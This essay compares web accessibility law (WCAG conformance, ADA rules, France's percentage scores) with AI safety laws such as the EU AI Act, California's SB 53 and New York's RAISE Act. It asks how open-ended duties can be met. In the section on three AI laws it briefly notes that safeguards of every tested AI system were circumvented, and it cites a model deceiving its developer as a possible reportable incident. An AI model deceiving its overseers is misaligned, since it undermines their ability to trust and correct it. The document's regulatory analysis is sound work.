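# Standards with No Definable Point of Full Compliance: What Web Accessibility Law Shows for AI Safety

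## Web accessibility rules and what full compliance would mean

Web accessibility is the practice of building websites and apps so that people with disabilities can use them. It has had an international technical standard since 1999, and governments in the United States, Europe, Australia and elsewhere have since written accessibility into law. Throughout that time, large websites have almost never managed to show that they fully meet the standard, and some of the laws have lacked a definition of full compliance. Lawmakers now face both problems in rules for AI safety, with far less experience to draw on.

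### Who an inaccessible site shuts out

Many blind people use the web through a screen reader, a program that turns the contents of a page into speech or braille. It works from the page's code, not its appearance. For example, an online shop's checkout button might be a picture of a cart. If the developer wrote "Checkout" into the code as the button's name, the screen reader reads out "Checkout, button". If the developer left the name out, it typically reads out only "button". Sighted customers see no difference, but without the name, a blind customer has to guess what the button does or press it to find out, and the page may have a dozen more buttons like it.

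Deaf visitors cannot follow a video without captions, and people who cannot use a mouse cannot use a menu that doesn't work with a keyboard. An inaccessible government website can also keep people from ordering a mail-in ballot or getting tax information, two examples the US Department of Justice gives in *New Rule on the Accessibility of Web Content and Mobile Apps* (2024).

### The technical standard

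The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the international body that develops the web's common protocols, published the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) on 5 May 1999. The first version had "checkpoints" at three levels of priority. In the announcement (W3C, 1999), W3C director Tim Berners-Lee said that "technologically it is not a very high bar". But two of the companies that endorsed the guidelines that day gave early signs that full compliance could be difficult. Boeing wrote that it did not yet fully comply, and IBM mentioned that it was managing over a million web pages.

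Version 2.0 followed in December 2008 and set the structure still in use. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0* (2008) has four principles: content must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust (meaning that many kinds of browser and assistive software can interpret it). Each principle contains guidelines, and each guideline contains success criteria, which are the testable part. The nameless checkout button fails criterion 4.1.2, which requires that software be able to determine the name and role of every control. Each criterion has a level, A, AA or AAA, with A the minimum. Laws usually require both A and AA. W3C advises against requiring AAA across whole sites, because some content cannot satisfy all the AAA criteria.

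Version 2.1 added 17 criteria in June 2018, and version 2.2 added nine more in October 2023. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, later versions keep the existing criteria unchanged, except for one about code syntax that W3C has retired, so a page that conforms to 2.2 also conforms to 2.1 and 2.0. W3C calls the successor, WCAG 3, an early draft.

W3C defines conformance as "satisfying all the requirements" of a standard, and it applies that definition only to whole pages, so a claim of conformance cannot leave out part of a page. In an example for its staff, the UK's Department for Education explains that a page does not conform if an interactive data report embedded in it is inaccessible, however good the rest of the page is. The condition also applies to sequences of pages. If one step between choosing a product and paying for it in an online shop does not conform, no page in the sequence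 conforms. WCAG 2.1 has 50 criteria at Levels A and AA, and a page that fails a single Level A criterion has the same formal status as a page that fails all 50.

W3C also warns that even a page that conforms at Level AAA will not be accessible to people with every type, degree or combination of disability, and that the gap is widest for people with cognitive, language and learning disabilities.

### The laws

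Five pieces of legislation account for most of what follows.

- **Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA, 1990)** binds state and local governments. In April 2024, after a rulemaking that had started in 2010, the Department of Justice adopted WCAG 2.1 Level AA for their websites and apps. Two years later the Department of Justice (2026) put the deadlines back, to 26 April 2027 for governments with a population of 50,000 or more and 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and for special districts.
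- **Title III of the ADA** binds businesses open to the public, from restaurants to private hospitals. It has no technical standard for websites, and a lawyers' briefing on Mondaq, *DOJ Extends ADA Title II Website Accessibility Deadlines for Governmental Entities* (2026), describes work on one as "paused indefinitely".
- **Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act** covers the technology of US federal agencies. It names WCAG 2.0, a clarity that the Bureau of Internet Accessibility, in *New Department of Justice ADA Web Accessibility Statement*, contrasts with the guidance for businesses.
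- **The EU's Web Accessibility Directive (2016)** covers public bodies. It took effect in stages between 2019 and 2021, and it states the duty in WCAG's four adjectives: perceivable, operable, understandable and robust.
- **The European Accessibility Act (2019)**, also a directive, reaches private companies that sell certain products and services, online shopping and consumer banking among them. Enforcement began on 28 June 2025, the date in the timeline of the accessibility vendor EqualWeb. Most organisations approach it, as W3C reports, through WCAG and a European standard, EN 301 549, whose current version uses WCAG 2.1.

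WCAG entered the law sooner in Australia. In *Standards and Guidelines on digital accessibility*, the Australian Human Rights Commission traces WCAG's standing under Australian discrimination law to a Commission decision of August 2000, about a year after the first version of WCAG came out.

### Conformance is not compliance

Conformance and compliance are different, though people use the words interchangeably. Conformance is a relation between a page and a technical standard, as that standard defines it. Compliance is a relation between a person or organisation and a legal duty. In May 2026, members of W3C's accessibility working group discussed whether a conformance model should cover who is responsible for a fault. The minutes (W3C, 2026) record the objection that responsibility belongs to compliance, and that conformance only measures how far a site meets the provisions.

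Although the Title II rule names WCAG, complying with the rule can require less than conforming to WCAG, more, or something different. A town may leave a 2018 PDF flyer for a Thanksgiving parade unchanged on its website, because the rule exempts most documents that were online before the deadline. The town complies even though the flyer does not conform. If a blind resident then asks for the flyer, the town will probably have to supply its contents in a form that person can use, and WCAG contains no such duty. A state parks department may build a booking app to another standard if it can prove that the app is at least as accessible and usable as WCAG would make it.

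### Two problems that often run together

Complaints that nobody can fully comply with web accessibility law tend to mix two problems with different causes.

A site fully complies with WCAG when every page meets every criterion at the chosen level. An evaluator can check this on a ten-page site, but it is harder to prove on a large site that keeps changing. W3C's working draft *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) describes sites that may change hundreds or even thousands of times a second, partly because outsiders post content. Such sites also assemble pages differently for each visitor according to location, device and preferences, so a page that passes for one person may fail for the next. Software can do only part of the checking. An automated test will accept "red, white, and blue bird" as the text alternative for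 an image, but it takes a person to see that the image is the American Airlines logo and that the text should say so.

A large site is unlikely to be free of faults even when each of its pages almost certainly is. If each page has a 99.9 percent chance of being free of faults, independently of the others, the chance for a whole site of *n* pages is 0.999 to the power *n*. That is about 90 percent for 100 pages, 37 percent for 1,000 pages and one in 22,000 for 10,000 pages. Real faults are not independent, because pages share templates. Fixing a fault in a template fixes it on every page built from that template, but one mistake in a template can also put a fault on thousands of pages.

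The draft's listed authors had Amazon affiliations, and a company with a vast and constantly changing site has an interest in a softer definition of conformance. That is a reason for care over the draft's proposed remedies, but its diagnosis does not depend on who wrote it. A separate draft on how to evaluate websites, with editors from a Dutch government agency and an accessibility consultancy, states that nobody can base a conformance claim for an entire website on a sample of its pages, since unidentified errors always remain possible (W3C, 2026). The owner of a site too large to check page by page therefore cannot claim conformance for the whole site without showing that the process behind every page guarantees it.

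The other problem is that the duty is undefined, most clearly in Title III. The Department of Justice's *Businesses That Are Open to the Public* describes a general requirement that businesses give people with disabilities an equal opportunity to access what they offer, and communicate with them as effectively as with anyone else. For buildings, the ADA turns that aim into measurements. A doorway needs 32 inches of clear width and a ramp may rise no more than one inch for every twelve inches of length, so a builder can check whether the work complies. The ADA has no such list for a web shop. No provision establishes that a site conforming perfectly to WCAG 2.2 meets the duty, or that a site with twenty failures breaches it.

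*The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and Public Accommodations in Web Services*, from the Congressional Research Service, observes that developers, litigants and courts have often turned to WCAG in the absence of binding regulations. WebAIM's *United States Laws* describes WCAG as the predominant way of measuring potential discrimination. WCAG gives businesses a target but not a definite point of full compliance, because a court that uses it as evidence can still find that a conforming site is not enough or that one with faults is acceptable.

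The two problems need different remedies. Better testing, or an explicit tolerance for small faults, makes compliance easier to prove but doesn't help when nobody has defined the duty. Naming a technical standard defines the duty but can make compliance hard to prove, as happened under Title II. Before 2024, a county had to offer "effective communication" online and could argue about what that meant. Counties now have a definite list of criteria, but one with a 50,000-page site cannot show that the site meets all of them.

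### Why laws have open words

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why laws contain words that do not settle every case. He considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. The meaning of "vehicle" does not decide the matter, so somebody has to choose. Hart called this feature of general words open texture and traced it to two limits on lawmakers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. Lawmakers who banned cars to keep a park quiet, for example, had not weighed that quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy.

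WCAG also has open texture, even though its criteria are written as testable statements. Criterion 1.1.1 requires an image to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". An image with no text alternative clearly fails. But for a photograph of a mountain on a hotel's website, it is unclear whether "mountain" is equivalent or whether the text has to be "view from the rooms". The same photograph in a geology course would need a different description.

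Sometimes lawmakers choose open words on purpose, and Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, analysed when that is sensible in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow's distinction concerns timing. With a rule, lawmakers settle what is allowed before anyone acts: no driving above 55 miles per hour. With a standard, a judge or official settles it afterwards: no driving at an excessive speed. (The vocabulary is unlucky. WCAG is a technical standard made up largely of what Kaplow would call rules, so "general standard" is the safer term for the open kind.)

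A rule costs more to write than a general standard, because someone has to research all the cases in advance. A standard costs more to use, because everyone who wants to obey it pays for advice and every court works out the answer afresh. If *P* is the extra cost of writing the rule and *d* is the saving each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper overall after *n* uses when *n* × *d* is greater than *P*. Rules therefore suit questions that come up often and have the same answer each time. Whether a button needs a name is one such question. It comes up on millions of pages, and litigating it would be wasteful. Rules also let people know in advance what they have to do. WebAIM notes that occasional contradictions between Title III cases make it hard to know how to apply the rulings. This uncertainty burdens businesses that want to obey the law as much as those that do not.

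There are good reasons to leave the wording of a rule open, even though it frustrates businesses. People can follow a precise rule to the letter and still defeat its purpose. A developer who names the cart button "button 47" meets 4.1.2, which requires only a name that software can find, but fails the more loosely worded 1.1.1, which requires the name of a pictorial control to describe its purpose. Precise rules also go out of date. Section 508 still refers to a text from 2008, which lacks the 26 criteria that W3C has added since, while a duty to communicate equally effectively applies to a new technology as soon as it appears. Open wording can let a duty vary with who has to meet it. Title III requires businesses to remove physical barriers where this is "readily achievable", so a large chain has to do more than a corner shop. Finally, W3C's own admission about Level AAA suggests that no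 one yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for needs as varied as those of people with cognitive disabilities.

A general standard can also become more specific. Kaplow pointed out that a court's decision in one case can serve as a rule for later cases like it.

### An "appropriate" level of robustness

The EU's AI Act (2024) contains a similarly open duty. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Robustness means, roughly, that the system keeps working properly when its inputs contain errors or its surroundings differ from what the developer expected. The article gives no figure. If a company tests its ranking software by rewording CVs without changing their substance, and the ranking shifts in two cases out of a hundred, the company cannot look up whether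 that is appropriate. The lack of a figure is reasonable because the same article governs systems for marking exams and assessing creditworthiness, and an error rate that is tolerable in one may be alarming in another.

If a standards body replaced the word with a number for this one use, such as one shift in a hundred, the company would have an end point but would then have to prove it had reached it. Applicants can word a CV in more ways than anyone can test, the result depends on which rewordings the tester tried, and the next software update may change it.

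## Sorting requirements into those that can be finished and those that cannot

A standard usually contains some requirements that can be finished and some that cannot. Article 15 of the AI Act requires companies to state their system's accuracy in its instructions, which anyone can confirm by reading them. It also requires the system to reach an "appropriate" accuracy, which no document can confirm. Anyone who writes, audits or enforces a standard should therefore begin by sorting each requirement into a class, and four classes cover most cases.

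| Class | Web example | AI example | When it is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable by machine or document | The page's code states what language the page is in | The developer has published a safety framework | When the check comes back positive |
| Needing human judgement | An image's text alternative serves "the equivalent purpose" | The remaining risk is "acceptable" | When someone with the authority to judge accepts it |
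| Unbounded | No page has a fault for any visitor | No prompt gets past the model's safeguards | Never: one failure disproves it, and no number of passed tests proves it |
| Tied to a moving state of the art | The site works with the screen readers people use now | The system reflects the current state of the art in AI | Only as of a given date |

One requirement can fall into two classes at once, as WCAG's rule on text alternatives does. An automated tool accepts "red, white, and blue bird" as the text alternative for the American Airlines logo because it checks only that text exists, but a person rejects it because the text is wrong.

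### How WCAG 2.0 tried to make every criterion testable

The first version of WCAG called for clear and simple language. Some developers ignored that checkpoint and others like it because they couldn't tell what would satisfy them. W3C's working group responded by requiring every success criterion in version 2.0 to be testable. Gian Sampson-Wild, who belonged to the group from 2000 to 2006, quotes its definition of "testable" in *Testability Costs Too Much* (A List Apart, 2007). A requirement was testable if a known algorithm could determine with complete reliability whether it had been met, or if the group believed that at least 80 percent of knowledgeable evaluators would reach the same conclusion. Requirements that met neither condition could appear only as advice.

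Gregg Vanderheiden, who chaired the group, explained in an email that "write clearly" could not be a criterion because ten people would differ on what counted as clear (Vanderheiden, 2004). A test cannot be more specific than the guideline behind it, so the testers would have to rely only on their own training.

The policy had benefits. WebAIM's *Testability in WCAG 2.0* points out that lawmakers can adopt measurable guidelines more easily, and that evaluators can check them remotely and partly by machine. The Department of Justice would be unlikely to write "use clear and simple language" into a binding rule for every county.

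The testability policy mostly hurt people with cognitive disabilities. The group dropped the clear-language checkpoint in April 2004. Sampson-Wild argued at the time for dropping the policy instead, and reports casting the only vote against extending it to every criterion. This account comes from the losing side, and WebAIM, which agreed with much of the argument, warned readers that Sampson-Wild might hold a grudge. In a comment on a post by the developer Gez Lemon, Sampson-Wild counted 21 checkpoints in the first version that helped people with cognitive disabilities, 11 of which had no counterpart in the 2.0 draft.

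Another commenter there, David MacDonald, replied that the count left out criteria written for other people. He knew a woman whose form of dyslexia prevented her from using a mouse, and the criteria on keyboard access were crucial to her job. Counted that way, nine of the Level A criteria helped some people with cognitive disabilities. But keyboard access does not help a person who can reach every part of a page and cannot understand the text.

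In June 2006 Lisa Seeman, a member of the group, organised a formal objection asking W3C to stop claiming that WCAG 2.0 defined the requirements for people with learning difficulties and cognitive limitations. "You cannot solve a problem if you claim to have already solved it," Seeman (2006) wrote. By Seeman's later count (2016), almost 60 organisations and individuals signed. The group's reply, which appears on accessibility writer Joe Clark's website, conceded that the guidelines did not meet every need but maintained that they addressed many aspects of cognitive disability.

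The same thing happened with version 2.1. A W3C task force on cognitive accessibility proposed 70 new criteria. W3C's 2020 draft on conformance challenges records that four to six were adopted, depending on how one counts, and only one at Level AA. Research reproduced in that draft describes the testability requirement as "a structural barrier" for people whose needs are hard to test. Much of the remaining advice went into a separate document, W3C's *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2019), which describes users whose difficulties are so persistent that they abandon tasks. A law that requires WCAG does not also require following that document.

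The group did not apply its policy evenly, either. Sampson-Wild had worked on a website for the Australian state of Victoria that had a photograph under the heading "Business Migrants". Several people thought the photograph needed no text alternative, and others suggested "a couple of business migrants chatting at work". Sampson-Wild recommended a sentence about opportunities for migrants in Victoria. When Sampson-Wild argued that eight out of ten testers would never agree on such a case, the group recorded in its issue tracker that nobody could measure the quality of the text, so the criterion did not cover it. A commenter on WebAIM's post offered a better defence, that testers don't have to write the same text and only have to agree that a given text would do. That is easier to achieve, but the 80 percent was a belief about testers, not a measurement, and later measurements of experienced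 evaluators were below it.

Replacing a vague word with a number did not always help. Version 2.0 replaced "clear and simple" with a Level AAA criterion that refers to a lower secondary reading level. WebAIM objected that this level is unrelated to who reads the site, and the research in W3C's draft found no consistent definition of it in any language.

For WCAG 3, W3C is trying a different method, which its explainer calls "assertions" (W3C, 2026). An organisation states that it followed a procedure, such as testing with users, and gives the date, the scope and a contact. Outside testers can check that the statement is complete but cannot verify the results of the procedure. An assertion thus replaces a question of judgement with a document that can be finished, but a finished document is little evidence that the page is any easier to understand. According to W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction*,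 assertions in the September 2026 draft count only towards reporting tiers above basic conformance.

### W3C's four challenges

The 2020 draft groups the difficulties of showing conformance on large sites under four headings.

**Human checking does not scale.** An icon of a paper clip often means "attachment", but image recognition would call it a paper clip, so a person has to check the description. W3C suggests reusing these judgements. If a shop takes all its product pictures from a library whose descriptions an expert has already checked, one judgement covers every page where a picture appears, provided the picture has the same meaning each time.

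**Pages have too many permutations to test them all.** A site may build a page differently for each visitor, so testers borrow methods from software engineering. They test each step of the publishing process separately and then in pairs. W3C says this reduces faults but cannot guarantee that none remain. In *What is WCAG conformance*, the accessibility consultancy Perkins Access advises its clients against claiming full conformance, partly because testers rarely try every combination of device, browser and assistive software. AI chatbots are even harder to test, because a chatbot composes a new answer to each prompt and nobody checks it before the user reads it.

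Some of a site's content comes from outsiders, such as customers who write reviews and advertisers who supply banners. WCAG 2 lets site owners either monitor this content and repair faults within two business days, or declare partial conformance if the page would conform without it. W3C considers both options inadequate, because a busy page may change hundreds of times in two days and the declaration warns visitors about a barrier without removing it. A site can refuse uploads that have no description, but customers may type anything to get past the prompt.

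WCAG was written for websites, but governments also apply it to documents and desktop software. The draft describes difficulties in doing this for 12 of the 38 Level A and AA criteria in WCAG 2.0. On some platforms no automated tool exists for a given criterion, so a person has to check even the parts that a machine could check on the web.

The first heading concerns judgement, and the next two make a fault-free site an unbounded requirement. The draft describes a moving target elsewhere. WCAG 2 requires sites to rely only on technologies that assistive software supports, but companies update that software on their own schedules, so a site can stop conforming even if its owner hasn't changed the code. According to research in the draft, strict conformance "typically has an expiry".

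### The contrast formula

Colour contrast looks like the ideal testable requirement. Under WCAG, normal-size text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 against its background, and large text needs at least 3:1. A program can check this at scale. *Colour Contrast on the Web* (2026) did so for 500 domains by reading the colours declared in archived copies of their pages.

The contrast ratio is (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ and L₂ are the luminance, or relative light output, of the lighter and darker colours on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white gives 1.05 / 0.05, or 21:1. Pure red has a luminance of 0.2126, so red on black gives 0.2626 / 0.05, about 5.3:1, and passes. But people with protanopia, a form of colour blindness that affects the eye's response to red light, have great difficulty telling red from black (Waller, 2022).

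The more common complaint concerns low vision, meaning impaired sight that glasses cannot correct. *Safe on Paper*, a post by pawn002, whose contrast-checking tool spread through US federal agencies, states that the formula produces "documented false passes for people with low vision". The post gives no data, but it argues that the formula leaves out the size and weight of letters and does not reflect modern displays. pawn002 prefers a newer formula, the Advanced Perceptual Contrast Algorithm (APCA), which estimates how different in lightness the two colours look.

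The two formulas often disagree. Waller generated 8,000 random background colours and found that black text passed the WCAG threshold on 5,298 of them. On 47 percent of those, it failed APCA at the threshold Waller chose. On a mid-grey background (145 on the scale from 0 to 255), black text passes WCAG with a ratio of about 6.7:1 and white text fails with about 3.2:1, yet APCA rates the white text as more legible. These results do not show which formula is right, and Waller asked for more research to settle it.

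Vision research supports part of the complaint. Xiong, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating Visibility and Reading Performance in Low Vision*, filtered text so that 36 people with normal sight saw it roughly as someone with low vision would. They then compared the results with those of 58 people who actually had low vision. From the simulation they derived an equation for the smallest print at which a person reads at close to full speed:

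print size = 0.65 + 0.95 × acuity − 0.21 × contrast sensitivity

All three quantities are logarithms, and a higher acuity score means worse sight. A tenfold loss of acuity therefore multiplies the print size a reader needs by about nine, and a tenfold loss of contrast sensitivity multiplies it by about 1.6. The equation predicted print size well for most of the real low-vision readers, but less reliably for those who needed the largest print.

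Other studies also found that size matters more than contrast. In *The Effect of Magnification and Contrast on Reading Performance*, the highest magnification brought reading speed close to normal in every type of simulated low vision, but the best contrast did not. Swapping the text and background colours leaves the WCAG contrast ratio unchanged, but it affects reading for at least some people. In *Visual rehabilitation of patients with corneal diseases*, patients with severe visual impairment read significantly faster on a black background, while patients with moderate impairment showed no difference.

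Whether someone with low vision can read a colour pair therefore depends on the person, the size of the print and which colour is in front. Some pairs that pass will be unreadable for some people at ordinary sizes. None of these studies tested the WCAG ratio itself, so they cannot show how often that happens or whether APCA would do better.

The formula also has a reasonable defence. The criterion takes some account of size by setting a separate threshold for large text, and another WCAG criterion requires that users be able to enlarge text to twice its size, which is the kind of help the research favours. Chris Lilley, a technical director at W3C, added in an email to Waller (Lilley, 2022, *Comments on your contrast ratio article*) that models that include the surroundings predict legibility better, but require measurements of the room's light and the rest of the screen. Web developers don't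 have these measurements, and the models do worse when someone guesses them. Lilley also found that APCA's shortcut for calculating luminance underestimates it, most of all for mid-range colours. He found the error in WCAG's own constants too small to show up in ordinary colours, but he too wanted more testing.

The rule has not changed. APCA's developer, Andrew Somers, argues in Inclusive Reading Technologies' *Tuttle and Buttle* that W3C has made the error permanent within WCAG 2, because anything that passes a later version must also pass the earlier ones. Somers runs the organisation that promotes APCA, but he is right that WCAG 2 can never approve a colour pair that version 2.0 fails, although W3C could add a stricter contrast test. W3C's drafts of WCAG 3 included APCA until July 2023, when the working group removed it for lack of support. The draft now describes the algorithm as "yet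 to be determined", and Roselli (2026), in *WCAG3 Contrast as of April 2026*, does not expect a finished WCAG 3 before about 2030.

A team that switches to APCA today takes a legal risk wherever it uses a color pair that fails WCAG's 4.5:1 minimum. A cautious team can use only pairs that pass both formulas, though by Waller's figures it would give up nearly half the backgrounds that WCAG allows for black text. Before adding APCA to the federal tool, pawn002 had to win over people worried about delay or liability and those responsible for keeping the rules consistent.

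In pawn002's view, the same could happen to AI benchmarks once procurement rules refer to them. Replacing the word "appropriate" in the AI Act with a score on a named test would give companies a requirement they could finish, but it would also write the test's mistakes into law.

### The wording of three AI laws

Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act cover high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed their start date. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, covers much the same companies and takes effect in January 2027.

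| Law | Operative words or duty | Class |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | A risk management system "established, implemented, documented and maintained" | Mostly document |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | Judgement |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" | Moving state of the art |
| AI Act, Article 15 | State accuracy levels in the instructions for use | Document |
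| AI Act, Article 15 | "An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Judgement |
| AI Act, Article 15 | "As resilient as possible" against errors and faults | Unbounded |
| SB 53 | "Write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework | Document, except "comply with" |
| SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | Document, once someone has classified the event |
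| RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | As for SB 53 |

A requirement that calls for numbers can still depend on judgement. Article 9 requires companies to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A company that makes CV-ranking software could write down beforehand that rewording a CV may change the ranking in at most one case in a hundred, run the test and file the result. An auditor can check all of that, but the thresholds must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the auditor still has to decide whether one in a hundred was a sensible figure. Article 9 does not specify who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice the company decides first, and a regulator may disagree later, even if the company followed a harmonised standard and so has a presumption of conformity. Article 8 also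 requires companies to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so what was good enough at launch may not be good enough later.

Article 15 also requires systems to resist outsiders who try to change how they behave. The UK AI Security Institute has reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so no company could comply if this meant resisting every attack. The article instead requires security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which makes compliance a matter of judgement.

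SB 53 relies much more on requirements a company can finish. A large developer has either published its framework or not, and a reader can check the website. The same goes for the report that must accompany a new model. For incident reports, someone first has to decide whether an event qualifies. A death that follows the theft of a model clearly qualifies. A model that deceives its own developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and engineers could disagree about that. Once the developer has classified the event, it must report it to a specified recipient by a deadline. The duty starts when the incident is discovered, so a company does not have to prove that no undetected incident exists.

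The words "comply with" are harder to sort, because whether a developer can finish complying depends on what it wrote in its framework. If the framework promises a particular test before each release, an auditor can check for the test. If it promises to keep risk "acceptable", the requirement again depends on an open-ended word, this time one in the company's own document. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to make few promises or vague ones, though it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks.

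The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 imposed a much more open-ended duty. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended Act drops that prohibition and follows California's approach of publishing, following and reporting. Developers can show that they have met these new duties, but the public lost a rule that addressed the danger directly. Under either state's law, a company can publish and report on time and still release a model that the earlier text might have prohibited.

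## Deciding how much failure still counts as compliance

A rule that addresses a danger directly, as the first version of the RAISE Act did, has to allow for some failure, because no large system is free of faults. WCAG allows for no failure, and legislators, regulators and W3C itself have tried several ways to relax that requirement without letting websites exclude people.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing

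WCAG 2.1 has 50 criteria at Levels A and AA. Suppose a team gets each criterion right on a given page 99 times out of 100. The chance that the page meets all 50 is 0.99 to the power 50, or 0.605, so about four pages in ten fail. If the team cuts its error rate to one in a thousand, a page has a 95.1 percent chance of passing. But a site of 100 pages involves 5,000 checks, so its chance of conforming is 0.999 to the power 5,000, or about 0.7 percent. For the site to have an even chance, the team could make only one error in about 7,200 checks.

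These figures assume that each check passes or fails independently, which is not true of real sites. Suppose the 100 pages come from five templates of 20 pages each, and every fault lies in a template. Then there are only 250 independent checks, and the chance of a faultless site rises from 0.7 percent to 78 percent. Sites still fail five checks on average, but the failures now come twenty at a time.

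The number of checks also varies from page to page. A page with no video automatically meets the criteria on captions. If only 20 of the 50 criteria apply to a page, and each is met 99 percent of the time, the page has an 82 percent chance of passing. But one criterion can cover many items. A shop's page with 80 product pictures needs 80 adequate text alternatives, and if the staff get each one right 99 percent of the time, the page has a 45 percent chance of meeting that criterion.

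While testing ways to score websites, W3C's accessibility working group found a large content site that met only 19 of 55 criteria, according to the minutes for 2 June in W3C's *AGWG Teleconference* (2026). The site did much better in tests with disabled users, most of whom had visual disabilities. One of the group's chairs explained that the site had very long pages with many different faults scattered across them, and that any one visitor met only a few. In W3C's minutes of 11 May, the chairs listed the rarity of full conformance among the main problems with WCAG 2, because it makes the standard hard to use in procurement. A buyer comparing five products that all fail can't tell from that result which is best.

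### "Substantial conformance"

The simplest way to allow for some failure is to add an adjective. Lawyers and consultants say that a broadly accessible site with some failures is in "substantial conformance". The phrase fits the way people judge websites, and under it the owner of a good site doesn't lose all credit over one mislabelled icon.

But W3C has never defined the phrase, and it has at least two plausible meanings: few failures, or no serious ones. Suppose a benefits form's only fault is that people who navigate by keyboard cannot reach the submit button, while another site has 400 faults, all of them unnecessary descriptions of decorative lines in the footer. The form has far fewer failures, but the other site is closer to conformance if failures are judged by their effect on users. Parties to a lawsuit can write their own tolerance into a settlement, but it binds only them.

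According to W3C's minutes, a member of the W3C group raised another weakness of counting faults in July 2026, which is that the error rate depends partly on how thorough the testing was. An owner who hires a careful auditor will find more faults than one who runs a free tool, so a tolerance based on a count would reward the owner who tested less thoroughly.

### France's percentage score

France turned the adjective into a number. Its government's accessibility standard, the RGAA, has 106 criteria drawn from Levels A and AA of WCAG. An auditor examines a sample of pages and calculates

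score = criteria met ÷ criteria that apply

A criterion counts as met only if every sampled page to which it applies meets it. If 60 criteria apply and the site meets 45, it scores 75 percent. A site is fully compliant at 100 percent, partially compliant at 50 percent or more, and non-compliant below 50 percent. The site shows its compliance level on its home page, and its owner must still fix the remaining failures.

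A score can rise as a site improves, so a ministry can set targets and compare results from year to year. The French formula also leaves out criteria that do not apply. When the W3C group counted those criteria as passes in its trial, most sites scored above 50 percent, even very bad ones. If 20 of 50 criteria apply to a page and it fails 10 of them, it scores 80 percent when the other 30 count as passes and 50 percent when they are left out. Gregg Vanderheiden, the group's former chair, suggested publishing both figures so that nobody would mistake a site with little content for one whose owner had worked on accessibility.

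The bands are so wide that sites at 51 percent and 99 percent get the same label. A more serious problem is that every criterion has the same weight. If 60 criteria apply to the benefits form with the unreachable submit button, it scores 98 percent, even though someone who depends on a keyboard cannot apply for benefits.

The US Department of Justice considered percentages when it wrote the Title II rule, including versions that would have given more weight to popular pages or severe barriers. It rejected them all for this reason and because it could not justify any particular percentage or formula. Very few commenters, all of them state or local governments, wanted a percentage, and even fewer suggested what it should be.

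Some problems with bands come from their labels. At the June meeting, one member proposed American school grades, with 50 percent as an F and 90 percent as an A, and Vanderheiden urged caution. A Dutch member replied that the Netherlands already uses a scale from A to E, where people do not consider a C good enough because they read the letters like those on an energy label.

### Buying the product that "best meets" the standard

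Section 508 requires US federal agencies to use technology that fully conforms to WCAG 2.0 at Level AA, but its standards make an exception when no product on the market conforms. The agency must then buy the product that "best meets" the standards and still suits its business needs. It must also document the decision and give people with disabilities another way to get the information.

This kind of tolerance needs no threshold, and an agency can always satisfy it, because some product is the best available. It also becomes stricter as vendors improve their products. The drawback is that the market sets the level of accessibility. If every payroll system on sale is unusable without a mouse, an agency complies by buying the least bad one.

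Someone still has to rank the products, and so decide which failures matter most. If one product fails three criteria, including keyboard access, and another fails nine minor ones, a buyer who only counts failures will choose the first and lock out any staff who rely on a keyboard. The ranking also depends on buyers reading what vendors disclose. A member of the W3C group remarked in May that procurement staff generally do not read conformance statements, even though they should.

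### The US minimal-impact rule

The Title II rule excuses some failures based on their effect on people. Under 28 CFR 35.205, a public body that falls short of WCAG 2.1 Level AA still complies if the failure has "such a minimal impact on access that it would not affect" disabled people's ability to get the same information as everyone else, interact with the site in the same ways, complete the same transactions, or otherwise take part in the same services. Disabled people must be able to do all of this "in a manner that provides substantially equivalent timeliness, privacy, independence, and ease of use".

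The last condition is demanding. In the Department of Justice's example, a person with limited use of their hands renews a professional licence through a state's online form, but needs much more time than other people, or has to ask someone for help and reveal personal information. The state cannot use the minimal-impact rule, even though the person renewed the licence.

The failures that could qualify are tiny, such as a contrast ratio of 4.45:1 where WCAG requires 4.5:1, word spacing of 0.15 times the font size where it requires 0.16, or a time limit of exactly 20 hours where the exception covers only longer limits. The Department also mentions criterion 4.1.1, a rule about code syntax that W3C has since retired. The Department doesn't promise that any of these failures will pass. The public body has to prove on the facts each time that its failure qualifies.

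The public body bears the entire burden of proof. According to the Department, it cannot meet that burden by showing that it received no complaints, and probably cannot meet it by pointing to a few disabled people who had no trouble. It has to show that the failure is of a kind that would not affect people with the relevant disabilities, such as deaf people when the failure involves captions. The Department changed "does not" to "would not" during drafting to make clear that a complainant need not identify a particular person harmed by the failure.

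A separate provision, 28 CFR 35.204, covers failures that do matter. It excuses a public body from doing anything that would cause "undue financial and administrative burdens" or fundamentally alter a service. The body must weigh the cost against all the resources available for that service. Its head, or a senior official with authority over its budget, must make the decision and give the reasons in writing. The body must still do whatever else it can to provide access.

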